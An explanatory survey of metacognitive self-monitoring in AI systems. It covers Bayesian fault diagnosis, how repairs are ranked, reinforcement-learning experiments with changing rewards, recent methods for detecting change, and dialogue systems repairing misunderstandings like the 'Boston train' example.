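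Cox and colleagues make a similar point when they call the monitor's network "knowledge light" and contrast it with Meta-AQUA, Cox's story-understanding program. Meta-AQUA takes a "knowledge-rich" approach, in which an explanation of a failure includes the chain of reasoning that led to it and marks the part most likely to be at fault. Suppose a man meets John and later calls him Bill. A knowledge-rich explanation might be that the man had stored the right name in memory, but under cues that did not match the situation in which he needed it. The system would then set itself the goal of correcting those cues. The monitor could not produce this explanation because it has no model of memory, but it can begin without anyone first writing a library of explanations.

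### Weighing the possible causes

The monitor usually can't observe a failure directly and has to infer it from the indications. In 2007, it did this by spreading activation, a method from a psychological theory of memory. A violated expectation activated the nodes linked to it, and these activated their own neighbours. By 2008, the group had turned the three ontologies into a single Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by links. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that influence it.

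Cox and Perlis explain that every variable in the network is either true or false. An indication is true if the monitor has observed it, a failure is true if it has occurred, and a response is true if it is likely to repair the failure. The monitor knows the values of the indications and calculates probabilities for the other variables.

The monitor uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior probability of each possible cause, which is its probability given the evidence. For each cause, the monitor starts with a prior probability, the one it assigned before receiving the evidence. It multiplies this by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that cause were the true one. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

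The following example uses invented numbers. It assumes that a missing reward has exactly one of three causes.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a missing reward | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.16 |
| Model error | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.140 | 0.76 |
| Chance | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.185, so the probability of model error is 0.140 divided by 0.185, or about 0.76. Before the reward went missing, the most likely hypothesis was chance, meaning that nothing was wrong. But chance alone rarely makes a reward disappear, so a single miss lowers its probability to 0.08 and makes model error the most likely explanation.

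A second miss would almost rule out chance. If misses are independent given the cause, the posteriors become 0.15 for sensor failure, 0.84 for model error and 0.003 for chance. The relative probabilities of sensor failure and model error barely change, because both make a missing reward about equally likely. Waiting for more misses therefore will not distinguish them. The monitor needs a test whose likely result differs between the two causes, such as checking the sensor on a reward known to be present.

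The real network is more complicated because it has a separate variable for each failure, so the monitor can assign a high probability to a broken sensor and an outdated model at once. The principle is the same, and the diagnosis still depends on the priors. In the simplified example, if the prior for model error were 0.05 instead of 0.20 and the prior for chance were 0.15 higher, the posteriors would be 0.36 for sensor failure, 0.42 for model error and 0.22 for chance, so the monitor would have no clear diagnosis.

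A designer adding the monitor to a new host will rarely have good estimates of how often the host's parts fail. Schmill and colleagues expected the monitor to use learned probabilities as well as prior ones, so experience could in principle correct a bad initial estimate. But that would take many failures, and a monitor meant to handle unfamiliar problems will often have little experience of the one it faces.

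### Which repair to try first

Belief passes from the failures to the responses, and the monitor then has to put the responses in order. The 2008 rule gives each one an expected cost:

expected cost = C × (1 − p)

Here C is the cost the host declared for the response, and p is the monitor's belief that the response will correct the anomaly. Schmill and colleagues write that the monitor implements responses "in reverse order of their expected cost". This presumably means lowest first, since the opposite order would favour high-cost repairs that seldom work.

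The rule favors responses that have a low cost or are likely to succeed. It multiplies a repair's cost, C, by its probability of failure, which gives the cost the host can expect to waste on a failed attempt. This differs from the usual expected cost because the host incurs C whether or not the repair works. Under this rule, a repair certain to succeed scores zero however high its cost.

This can put repairs in the wrong order. Suppose that further evidence has made a model error almost certain and that the learner can either raise its exploration rate or reset its Q-values. In this invented example, raising exploration has a cost of 2 and works with probability 0.6, while a reset has a cost of 10 and works with probability 0.95. Multiplying each cost by the probability of failure gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for raising exploration and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the reset, so the reset goes first under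 the rule.

But the learner can try one repair and use the other only if the first fails. Starting with exploration uses 2 units, plus another 10 in the 40 per cent of cases where exploration fails, for an average of 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6. Starting with the reset uses an average of 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 10.1. If the two repairs succeed independently, the learner has a 98 per cent chance of recovering in either order, so the rule makes it use about two-thirds more units for the same chance of recovery.

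With two repairs, A and B, trying A first is cheaper when

C(A) + (1 − p(A)) × C(B) < C(B) + (1 − p(B)) × C(A)

This simplifies to C(A)/p(A) < C(B)/p(B). The monitor should therefore start with the repair that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of success. The ratio is about 3.3 for exploration and 10.5 for the reset.

Delay could change which repair to try first, because a learner may keep losing reward while it waits to see whether extra exploration has helped. If it lost another 12 units this way with every failed attempt, starting with the reset would be slightly better. A designer could include this loss in the calculation, but the simple rule has no separate term for it.

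Other accounts give the monitor a different rule. Anderson and colleagues (2007) had it implement responses in order of expected utility, and Cox and Perlis (2011) wrote that it finds the response with the highest expected utility. Neither account gives a formula, but expected utility usually means p × V − C, where V is the value of fixing the problem. If V is 20 in the example, exploration has an expected utility of 10 and the reset 9, so the monitor tries exploration first. If V is 30, exploration has an expected utility of 16 and the reset 18.5, so it tries the reset first.

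This rule does count the resources used by a repair that succeeds. But if the monitor scores each response separately, it still ignores that it can usually try the more demanding repair if the less demanding one fails. With V at 30, it would again choose the order that uses more resources on average.

### The general responses

The response ontology depends on the group's claim that a few general strategies are enough for most problems. The main considerations in choosing among them are whether the trouble is likely to pass, how serious a wrong move would be, and whether anyone is available to help.

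| Response | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | The cause is probably temporary and another attempt is cheap | A user has not answered, so a dialogue program repeats its question |
| Ignore the anomaly | The effect is small, or nothing suggests that it will recur | A learner misses one reward but collects the next as usual |
| Check data or equipment | Several causes could produce the symptom and a test would separate them | A learner tests its reward sensor before it discards its Q-values |
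| Make small random changes | The system is stuck without a diagnosis, and small movements are safe | A robot caught on something it cannot detect shifts back and forth |
| Ask for help | Someone within reach has knowledge that the system lacks | A dialogue program asks what an unknown word means |
| Start training | The problem will probably recur and the system is able to learn | A robot practises on a surface where its usual way of moving fails |
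| Give up | Further effort would cost more than the goal is worth | A rover abandons one rock sample to save power for others |
| Shut down | Carrying on could cause damage | A vehicle stops its motors when its wheels spin without moving it |

Cox and colleagues add two other repairs, recalibrating the sensors and postponing the task. Postponing makes sense when the goal is still worth pursuing but is blocked by something likely to change, such as a road closed until evening.

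Some of these responses work best in sequence. Haidarian and colleagues describe a dialogue program that repeats its question when the user stays silent. If repetition does not help, it asks whether everything is all right. If there is still no answer, it may stop expecting one in the near future. This last step stops the alarms by changing the program's expectation, without getting an answer. That is sensible if the user has left the room, but a monitor that lowered its expectations too readily would stop reporting real failures.

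Training takes longer than most of the other responses and needs more supervision. Cox and Perlis discuss using the loop to decide what, when and how to learn. The monitor would then start a training programme and follow its progress. Anderson and colleagues point out that people also decide to stop practising when a skill is good enough for their purposes, or when practice isn't working, is taking too long or no longer matters. A monitor needs expectations about all of these, because a training run that never improves performance can use more resources than the original fault.

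### Checking a repair

The monitor treats a response as a hypothesis about what will work. While the host carries it out, the monitor stores the state of the three ontologies and waits for feedback. If no further expectation fails, it regards the anomaly as resolved and can make the change permanent. Making the change permanent is reasonable for a corrected model but less reasonable for a raised exploration rate. Once the learner has found the reward again, it no longer needs the extra random moves, which now lower its performance.

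The monitor can detect that a repair has failed if the host reports the failure or the same expectations continue to be violated. Deciding when to give up on a repair is hard. Relearning a policy takes time, so performance may still be poor shortly after a reset that will eventually work. Other repairs depend on a reply from the host or on luck. In 2008, Schmill and colleagues called this decision "quite complex" and were still working on it.

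When the monitor classifies a repair as failed, it updates its record of the original anomaly. It lowers the probability that the response will solve the problem and adds any new indications that appeared while the host was carrying out the response. It then reruns inference over the whole network, recalculates the scores and recommends the best remaining response. The 2007 version did something similar without probabilities, by sending an inhibitory signal back along the path that had led to the failed response.

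In the earlier example, the posteriors after one missing reward were 0.76 for model error, 0.16 for sensor failure and 0.08 for chance. Suppose the monitor then resets the Q-values, gives the learner time to relearn, and finds that an expected reward is missing again. A reset usually fixes a model error, so let the probability of this second miss be only 0.1 if a model error was the cause. It stays at 0.6 for sensor failure and 0.02 for chance. The new posteriors are 0.56 for sensor failure, 0.43 for model error and 0.01 for chance. Sensor failure is now the most likely explanation, so the monitor has good reason to check the sensor before adjusting the learning again.

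Schmill and colleagues allow the probability assigned to a failed response to fall to zero. This is too severe for a repair that works only some of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so no later evidence can raise one from zero. A few random movements may free a stuck robot on the fourth attempt after failing on the first three, but a monitor that had ruled them out would not try them again.

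Schmill, Josyula and colleagues distinguish recovery, which lets the system carry on, from repair, which prevents the problem from happening again. In their example, a user tells a dialogue program to send "the Boston train" to New York. Several trains are in Boston, and the program sends the wrong one. The user says "no", which contradicts the recorded intention. The program recovers by deleting that intention and asking for a new command. But if the user repeats the same words, the same contradiction will appear. The monitor then considers the other possible cause, the procedural model, and the program reconsiders its assumption that any train in Boston would do. It then sends a different one.

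Finally, a repair can damage a working system. Schmill and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people sometimes make worse decisions when they examine their own reasons. They suggest that this may be true only when the underlying reasoning is already adequate, and that a violated expectation shows that the reasoning is inadequate. But the violation may be a false alarm. In the worked example, the chance of this was 8 per cent, and a reset would then throw away a good policy.

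### When repairs keep failing

The monitor checks its own repairs by the same method it uses for everything else. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a form of recursion, since the system must be able to detect that a change to itself is going badly and then change something else. Without a limit on this recursion, the system could spend all its time correcting earlier repairs.

The simplest limit on repair attempts is the finite list of responses. If the monitor rules out each response that fails, it can make at most one attempt per entry. Asking for help and moving on to something else are near the end of the list, and neither requires a correct diagnosis.

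If the monitor only lowers its estimate of how likely a failed response is to work, as it should for repairs that depend on luck, it may try the same response many times. The length of the list then doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the monitor has to rely on Anderson and Perlis's limit on time without progress. This limit applies to the whole goal, so it holds however many layers of repair are under that goal.

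The monitor also has to determine whether a new violation belongs to an old anomaly. It opens a fresh copy of the ontologies for each new anomaly, where a response that has already failed has its original probability again. If the monitor treats a recurrence as a new problem, it may therefore recommend the same repair that just failed. Conversely, if the reward moves a second time soon after a successful reset, the monitor may infer that the reset failed and start looking for a fault in a working sensor.

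## Retraining when the rewards change

In 2006 experiments on changing rewards, Anderson and colleagues added five kinds of monitor to the same reinforcement learner and compared each version with the unmonitored learner. The best monitor raised the average score by about 7 per cent, with most of the benefit coming when the rewards changed by a large amount.

### How Q-learning works

The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for every action in every state. The entry Q(s, a) estimates how much reward will follow if the learner takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each action, the learner updates one entry:

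Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, b) is the highest entry for any action b in that state. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate, α, determines how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. Anderson and colleagues set α to 0.5 and γ to 0.9.

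Suppose a reward of 10 lies next to square A, and collecting it ends the journey. After enough visits, the entry for stepping from A into the reward is close to 10. The entry for moving to A from its neighbour B is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the entry for moving to B from the next square along is 8.1. The learner reaches the reward by choosing the move with the highest entry in each square.

In a world that stays the same, Q-learning eventually finds the best policy, whatever values its table starts with. If the world changes slowly, Q-learning stays close to the best policy. An ordinary Q-learner therefore already has some perturbation tolerance, and a monitor is useful only if it speeds up recovery.

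### Why unlearning is slow

Suppose the reward of 10 becomes a penalty of −10. The next time the learner steps into it from A, the entry for that step drops to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0, and another visit would lower it to −5. The learner soon stops taking that step.

The entries further away take much longer to correct. They still direct the learner towards the old reward. Each one changes only when the learner uses it, and then it moves towards the value of a neighbouring square, which is also out of date. Suppose the learner goes back and forth between two squares whose best entries are both 8. The first move lowers one entry to 8 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 8 − 8) = 7.6. The next lowers the other to 7.42. Both entries take about 20 moves to halve, and the rest of the grid has the same outdated values. Anderson and colleagues call these squares "transitional attractors" because they attract the learner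 without containing any reward.

A penalty that turns into a reward is even harder to learn about, because the learner reaches it only by a random step, with a 1 in 80 chance per turn even from a neighbouring square. In the experiment, the learner moved to a random square after each reward. Only 2 of the 62 possible squares bordered any one reward, so the chance that its next move would uncover the change was 2/62 × 1/80, or about 1 in 2,500. A visit would raise the entry only from −10 to 0, which might still be lower than the outdated entries for other actions.

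### The experiment

The learner moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. All its entries started at zero. It took 10,000 actions with the rewards fixed, enough to learn a very good but imperfect policy. At step 10,001 the rewards changed abruptly, and the learner continued for another 10,000 steps.

The starting rewards for the two corners included pairs such as [10, −10], [25, 5] and [19, 21]. Combining the starting pairs with the new ones and removing duplicates gave 22 perturbations. Anderson and colleagues ran each one 20 times and averaged the results.

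Each learner's score was its average reward per turn divided by the best possible average. For the pair [25, 5], the best policy is always to head for the 25, which is about seven steps away on average, so the best possible average is 25/7, or 3.57 per turn. Dividing by this figure makes scores comparable between worlds with large and small rewards. No learner could score a perfect 1, because they all kept taking some random actions.

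To compare large changes with small ones, they estimated the degree of each perturbation:

degree = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

T is the number of squares in which the best direction changes, counting all 64 squares for simplicity. V⁺ is 1 if a penalty becomes a reward and 0 otherwise. V⁻ is 1 if a reward becomes a penalty. V⁺ has the higher weight because it is hard to discover a reward in a place the learner avoids.

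When [10, −10] becomes [−10, 10], the best direction changes in every square, one penalty becomes a reward, and one reward becomes a penalty, so the degree is 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. When [25, 5] becomes [5, 25], every direction changes but neither reward changes sign, so the degree is 4. When [19, 21] becomes [21, 19], no direction needs to change and the degree is 0.

The ordinary Q-learner performed worse after larger perturbations, with a correlation of −0.85 between the degree of perturbation and performance. This correlation is not fully independent evidence, because Anderson and colleagues chose the terms and weights used to calculate degree after working out what would cause a Q-learner trouble. It partly confirms that they had identified the right difficulties.

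### Five monitors

The simple monitor discarded the whole policy after three missed rewards in a row, so it was slow to react when rewards changed sign.

The sensitive monitor also discarded the policy after three anomalies, but it counted more kinds of anomaly. These were an unexpected reward, a wait between rewards three times as long as expected, and a fall in average reward per turn to 85 per cent of the expected level.

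Two further versions used the sensitive monitor's detector but kept the policy and raised the exploration rate, ε. One held ε at 0.8 for 2,000 turns and then returned it to 0.05. The other raised it to 0.8 and lowered it steadily to 0.05 over the same period.

The sophisticated monitor chose between discarding the policy and exploring more. It used a decision tree to score each anomaly for seriousness:

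| Anomaly | Score |
|---|---|
| A penalty has become a reward | 4 |
| A reward has become a penalty, and the expected reward was above average | 4 |
| A reward has become a penalty, and the expected reward was not above average | 2 |
| An above-average reward has fallen to less than 75 per cent of its expected value | 3 |
| Any other unexpected reward | 1 |
| The wait for a reward is three times the average | 2 |
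| Average performance is below 80 per cent of the expected level | 2 |

After three anomalies, the monitor added up their scores. If the total was above 7, it discarded the policy. Otherwise it raised ε by a tenth of the total, an increase that faded over 2,000 turns. It ignored reports of long waits or poor performance that were repeated within 50 turns. After each repair, it waited 2,000 turns before responding again.

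When the rewards swap fully from [10, −10] to [−10, 10], the learner expects 10 and receives −10, which scores 4. A second visit, from the other neighbouring square, scores another 4, and a long wait for the next reward adds 2. Because the total is 10, the monitor discards the policy. This is the right response to a change of degree 8.

When the rewards change from [19, 21] to [21, 19], a learner that expects 21 and receives 19 has lost about 10 per cent of an above-average reward, so the anomaly scores 1. Receiving 21 instead of 19 also scores 1. Three such anomalies total 3, and the monitor raises ε from 0.05 to 0.35. This is much milder than starting again, but still wasteful, because the policy was already right. The procedure must respond once three anomalies have accumulated, even if no change is needed.

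The scoring can also underestimate a serious change. Three long waits total only 6, so a learner that wanders without finding any reward will explore more but keep its outdated policy. Anderson and colleagues saw a similar problem when rewards changed sign. The sophisticated monitor sometimes did worse than the sensitive one because the learner's policy kept it away from evidence of how much had changed. The researchers suggested making the learner visit particular squares, or all of them, after an anomaly, regardless of its policy.

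### What the monitors gained

The first column of scores covers all turns after the change. The second covers only the last 2,000 turns, and Anderson and colleagues reported those scores for only four of the versions.

| Version | All turns after the change | Last 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor | 0.545 | not reported |
| Sensitive monitor | 0.546 | 0.64 |
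| Steady high ε | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying ε | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated monitor | 0.567 | not reported |

The sophisticated monitor averaged 0.567, about 7 per cent higher than the standard Q-learner's 0.530, and the simple monitor averaged about 3 per cent higher. These averages combine perturbations of very different sizes. The simple monitor's advantage over the standard Q-learner grew with the degree of perturbation (the correlation between degree and the ratio of their scores was 0.79). After the smallest perturbations, it did slightly worse than the standard Q-learner because it discarded a good policy and had to relearn it.

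The two exploring versions show how much the ranking depends on when the measurement stops. Holding ε at 0.8 gave the worst average over 10,000 turns but the best performance at the end. The learner first lost reward by moving mostly at random, then gained from knowing the grid better. After 10,000 turns it was 0.020 × 10,000, or 200 units, behind on this scale. If both learners had kept scoring at their final rates, it would have caught up in another 2,000 turns. Extra exploration therefore makes more sense when the world changes rarely, because the learner has longer to use what it finds.

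### How much the experiment shows

The results support the idea that a learner can do better by recognising a serious change and starting again. They offer weaker support for the claim that one monitor will work across many systems. The sophisticated monitor depends on numbers that Anderson and colleagues set by hand, including the scores in the tree, the limit of 7, and the waits of 50 and 2,000 turns. They designed it to fix weaknesses they had seen in the earlier monitors, then tested it on the same kinds of change in the same grid. A fairer test would have fixed the numbers first and used a world that hadn't been used to choose them.

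Each run also contained only one change, so the experiment hardly tested the drawback of waiting 2,000 turns after each repair.

Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose a small grid. They reasoned that recovery would be harder in a more complex world, so if a learner had trouble even here, the problem must be common. That is a fair argument about the problem, but it doesn't show that discarding the policy is a good remedy in larger worlds. A learner can soon rebuild a policy for 64 squares, but in a world with millions of states, discarding the policy could destroy months of training to correct a change in one corner.

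The standard Q-learner was also a weak baseline. Its learning and exploration rates stayed fixed, and it had no method for handling change beyond ordinary learning. The paper discusses other approaches, including a 2003 system by Tsumori and Ozawa that stored old policies and recalled them when a familiar environment returned, but it doesn't test any of them. Its tables also omit the spread of results between runs, so readers can't treat the difference between 0.545 and 0.546 as meaningful or judge the uncertainty around the 7 per cent gain.

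Published descriptions of the experiment disagree about whether the sophisticated monitor ever did worse than standard Q-learning. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues wrote that it did as well or better in all cases. In a 2010 summary, Haidarian and colleagues wrote that it did better overall "despite some under-performance in response to mid-range perturbations". The averages fit either statement. The later one is more cautious and comes from some of the same researchers, so it seems safer to assume that the monitor sometimes hurt performance.

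The other difference concerns SARSA and prioritized sweeping, two other reinforcement-learning methods. The 2006 paper reports that unmonitored learners using these methods responded to perturbations much as the Q-learner did, and infers that they "would benefit equally" from a monitor. The group's 2008 article presents this benefit as something they had tested. Without separate scores for those learners, there is measured evidence of a benefit only for Q-learning.

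### Learning all the time

A simpler way to handle change is to keep learning without a monitor, as the standard Q-learner in the experiment did. The main advantage Anderson and colleagues claim for a monitor is that the learner can wait to explore until something goes wrong.

The experiment did not test this advantage. All the monitored learners also kept learning, with ε at 0.05 between repairs. A comparison with a learner with a frozen policy would probably have favoured the monitor far more.

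Learning all the time has another drawback, which the grid experiment could not show because the old rewards never returned. A neural network that trains on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned on earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Much of the research on continual learning is about adding new skills without losing old ones. Discarding a policy avoids the conflict between old and new knowledge by giving up all the old knowledge, so the learner must start again if the previous conditions return.

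Vargas Mazuera (2025) combined continual learning with a form of self-monitoring in *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*. He used a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, and added a second network that evaluates the first. To protect old skills, he kept a frozen copy of the network from the previous game as a "teacher". The "student" network learned the new game with a training penalty for moving too far from the teacher's weights and internal features.

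The agents played simplified Atari games for 100,000 steps each. The system forgot less than an ordinary deep Q-network after learning one new game, but it showed catastrophic forgetting after two or more. Each version had only three runs, with different random starting conditions. The protection was also active throughout training rather than triggered by an anomaly, so even the positive result gives little evidence about whether noticing a failure and then choosing a repair would help.

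### Detecting changes with statistics

Researchers now study the problem in the 2006 experiment as non-stationary reinforcement learning. Some of their methods, like the simple monitor, run an ordinary learner, look for a change, and restart the learner when they find one. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) describes a recent example that can be added to many existing learners.

DARLING divides time into episodes with a fixed number of steps. In most episodes, the learner acts and learns as usual. At regular intervals, DARLING runs a probing episode, choosing actions at random and using the results only to look for changes. It keeps a separate history of the rewards and next states for every combination of state, action and step in the episode. If any history shows a change, it resets the learner and clears all the histories.

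DARLING examines a history with a generalised likelihood ratio test. The test splits the history at every possible point and measures how much better two separate averages, one for each side, fit the data than a single average. It reports a change if the improvement at any point exceeds a threshold, which depends on the number of readings and how often the designer will accept a false alarm.

For example, suppose 20 readings average 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and later readings average 3. If both averages hold exactly, the improvement for n later readings is 20n/(20 + n) × 2²/2. With DARLING's formula for the threshold and a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, the test reports a change at the seventh low reading, when the improvement is 10.4 and the threshold is 9.5. If the later readings average 4, the test never reports a change, however many arrive, because 20 earlier readings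 are too few to establish such a small difference. The designer still has to choose how many false alarms to accept, but the calculation replaces rules such as "three anomalies in a row".

DARLING monitors the world's rewards and transitions, whereas the metacognitive loop monitors the learner's own performance. MASTER, a rival to DARLING, is closer to the loop in this respect. It uses a mathematical guarantee that limits how much reward a learner can lose in an unchanging world, and it restarts the learner if the losses exceed that limit. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in a world with a finite table of states, MASTER would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before this test could detect anything. They also found an error in the proof of MASTER's performance that they believe nobody can repair.

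Monitoring one's own performance may still work. MASTER's expectation is a worst-case limit, so a learner can perform very badly while staying within it. The 2006 monitors used a much stricter standard, the learner's own past performance, and reacted within one short run.

DARLING also comes with a guarantee, about a quantity called dynamic regret. This is the total reward a learner loses by comparison with one that always has the best policy for current conditions. With S states, A actions, H steps in an episode, N changes and T episodes, DARLING's regret grows no faster than

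√(S × A × H³ × N × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many changes therefore double the bound. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this growth in the worst case, again apart from those factors.

The guarantee holds only if the changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state often enough. These conditions are hard to meet even in a small world. For a grid of 64 squares with four actions, episodes of 20 steps and a total of 50,000 episodes, DARLING's formula sets the probing rate at about one episode in 730 before the first restart. Probing this rarely loses very little reward, but it would produce only about 1,400 readings for 5,120 combinations of square, action and step.

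Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING in ten simulated environments for 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. This is a much harder test than a single switch in one grid. DARLING collected more reward than every competing method in all the settings with abrupt changes, even though almost all the experiments violated its theoretical conditions. However, it can't handle an infinite set of actions, and Anderson and colleagues' objection that a system cannot monitor the whole world still applies to hosts with too many actions to list.

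### Changes that leave no trace

The new methods are consistent with the 2006 experiment's finding that a settled learner tends to miss changes in places it avoids. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards.

Their method, DAL, forces the learner to try a chosen set of actions at intervals. The set does not have to include every action if the rewards are related. For example, if each action selects 3 of 12 items and reveals the result for each one selected, four actions can check all 12. DAL outperformed earlier methods in nine kinds of bandit problem. A version that learned which actions to probe did better and detected changes sooner than one that probed them in a fixed order.

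Forced probing is the kind of directed exploration that Anderson and colleagues suggested for their grid, but they proposed it as a response to an anomaly, to find out how much had changed. DAL probes before there is any anomaly, so it can also detect rewards that have improved without causing a drop in performance. However, it regularly loses a small amount of reward while nothing is wrong, which the loop was supposed to avoid.

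Some changes make that drawback unavoidable. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) considers a robot with a weakened joint that its current task never uses. The robot's observations have exactly the same probabilities as they would with a healthy joint, so no monitor could detect the fault by watching longer. The learners in the 2006 grid took occasional random actions, but with ε at zero they would be in the same position as this robot.

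Nguyen and Huynh's method tests particular parts of the robot by moving them and compares the responses with those predicted for healthy and faulty parts. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each part is faulty, and it chooses the next test by how much the test should reduce the expected loss relative to the resources the test uses. It then estimates how much strength the faulty part has left and adjusts the robot's policies for the tasks it may face later.

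For each possible task, the method also calculates a cautious estimate of performance:

L = μ − σ × √((1 − p)/p)

Here μ is the predicted average score, σ is its standard deviation, and p is the accepted probability that the true score is below L. When p is 0.1, L is three standard deviations below μ. If μ is 100 and σ is 10, L is 70. If the task required a score of at least 80, the robot would switch to a safe fallback.

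This method comes closest of these recent ones to the full loop, because it separates finding the fault from choosing what to do and can conclude that the robot should not attempt a task. But it needs more preparation than Anderson and colleagues had in mind, because the designer must measure the responses of healthy and faulty parts in advance. It also assumes that at most one part has changed.

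### Learners that monitor themselves

Recent attempts to build self-monitoring into the learner have had mixed results. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) tested an agent that had to find food and avoid predators. She added modules that estimated the agent's confidence, measured its surprise, predicted its future internal states and adjusted how strongly it discounted later rewards. In the harder version of the environment, the predators alternated between active and passive phases, and some of the food was poisonous but looked the same as the rest.

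Over 20 runs with different random starting conditions, the modules gave no statistically significant benefit. Their outputs had become almost constant, and changing them artificially had almost no effect on what the agent did. The agent did not have to use the modules' outputs, and after training it ignored them.

Xie then made the agent's decisions depend on the modules. For instance, low confidence increased exploration, and the predictions of its future state went directly into the part of the network that chose actions. This version did better than the one with optional modules by 0.62 standard deviations, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Its advantage over an agent with no self-monitoring was only 0.15 standard deviations and could easily have been chance (p = 0.67). An agent of similar size without the modules performed about as well.

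The 2006 monitors could discard the policy or change ε directly, so they could not be ignored. Xie's result suggests that a monitor needs such control to have any effect, but her comparison with the unmonitored agent gives no good evidence that this control is enough to improve performance.

In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang, Su and Li (2026) describe a monitor that controls the learning rate. It tracks how much the learner's prediction errors vary and keeps a "trust" score between 0 and 1. The score falls quickly when the errors become less stable and recovers slowly when they settle down. When trust is low, the learner makes smaller updates.

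To test it, they took 23 saved versions of a learner from one training run and temporarily disrupted the training of each. The disruption randomly reversed the sign of the signal that indicates whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, so training often reinforced the learner's mistakes. They then let training continue normally and compared the learner with and without monitoring.

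The monitored learner had the better final score in 13 cases and the worse one in 10. It recovered more efficiently in 12 cases and less efficiently in 11. If each case were a fair coin toss, 13 or more wins out of 23 would occur about a third of the time, so these results are weak evidence of any benefit. They do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method "significantly reduces late-stage training failures". The abstract also refers to corrupted rewards, but the experiment corrupted the learning signal and left the rewards unchanged. The paper describes the method in terms of prediction errors, but the monitor in the experiment reacted to drops in the learner's total reward.

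The benefit varied with the size of the disruption. The monitored learner recovered more efficiently in only 4 of the 11 mild cases but in 6 of the 8 moderate ones. In the 4 severe cases, the two learners were level. With so few cases, this pattern may be chance, though it resembles the 2006 finding that intervening after a small disturbance can do more harm than good.

Zhang and colleagues' monitor responds to trouble by slowing learning, while the 2006 monitors increased exploration or restarted learning. Slower learning makes sense when the learning signal is corrupt, because the learner takes in fewer bad updates before the signal recovers. If the world has changed, the new signals are correct and slower learning only prolongs the use of an outdated policy. Performance falls in both cases, so a monitor can't choose the right response from the drop in performance alone.

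## Asking for help and repairing misunderstandings in dialogue

A dialogue program can ask the person it is talking to what has gone wrong, whereas a learner on a grid has to work it out from its rewards. Haidarian and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the loop had been applied mainly to conversation between people and computers. The Maryland group first added self-monitoring to TRAINS-96, a system for directing trains by conversation, and then built ALFRED, which turns typed English into commands for other systems.

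### Talking about the conversation

People often interrupt a conversation to talk about the conversation, for instance to ask what a word meant or to say "no, the other one". The group calls this meta-dialogue. Perlis and Purang (1998), in *Conversational Adequacy*, argue that it is the essence of communication. Josyula, Anderson and Perlis (2003), in *Towards domain-independent, task-oriented, conversational adequacy*, give the example of someone buying a train ticket in a foreign country. The traveller and the clerk share few words, but they can finish the task by clarifying and confirming as they go.

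In *Meta-language for Dialog Management*, Anderson and Lee tried to measure how common such talk is. They took 5,900 lines of radio interviews, picked out those that managed the conversation, for example by changing the topic, and counted how many of these used language about language. Under a strict definition of managing the conversation, 151 of 270 lines did (56 per cent, although Anderson and Lee report 60), and under a broader one, 407 of 741 did (55 per cent). Across all the lines, only 18 per cent used language about language.

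This supports a close link between managing a conversation and talking about language, at least in interviews, which Anderson and Lee chose because they involve explicit management. It doesn't show how much better a program would perform if it could take part in such talk.

Corrections are difficult because "no" can refer to several things. In *Representations of Dialogue State for Domain and Task Independent Meta-Dialogue*, the 1999 article that describes the TRAINS-96 work, Traum, Andersen and colleagues examine recordings of one person guiding another around a map. In one exchange, the guide says to go left and the follower replies "right, okay". The guide takes "right" as a direction and answers "No, left", although the follower had understood the instruction.

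In another, the guide sends the follower towards a train crossing and then up the west side of a waterfall. The follower can't fit the two parts of the route together, because the crossing on his map is north-west of the waterfall. He says so, and the guide replies that she meant a different crossing. The conflict between the two instructions exposed a mistake about which crossing she meant, and the group wanted a program to find mistakes in the same way.

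### The Boston train

TRAINS-96, a program from the University of Rochester, lets a user tell it where to send trains and shows their movements on a map. Suppose the user says "Send the Boston train to New York" when two trains, Metroliner and Bullet, are in Boston. The program sends Metroliner, and the user says "No, send the Boston train to New York."

The original program handled this as two unrelated commands, undoing the last move and then interpreting the new request as if the first had never happened. So it chose Metroliner again, and would keep choosing it however often the user objected. The same procedure works well when the correction contains new information, as in "No, send Bullet". But here the only new information is that the user has rejected the first result, and the program discarded that when it undid the move.

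Traum and colleagues replaced the module that managed the conversation and kept most of the rest of the system, including the parser, the planner and the map display. Their module keeps six records of each exchange. If a record is missing or doubtful, the program could ask specifically about the stage that record covers.

| Record | What it contains in this case | A question about it |
|---|---|---|
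| Words | "Send the Boston train to New York" | What was the third word? |
| Literal interpretation | Move a train that is at Boston to New York | Is Metroliner an engine? |
| Specific request | Move Metroliner to New York | Which train did you mean by "Boston train"? |
| Plan | The route Metroliner will take | Is it all right to go through Albany? |
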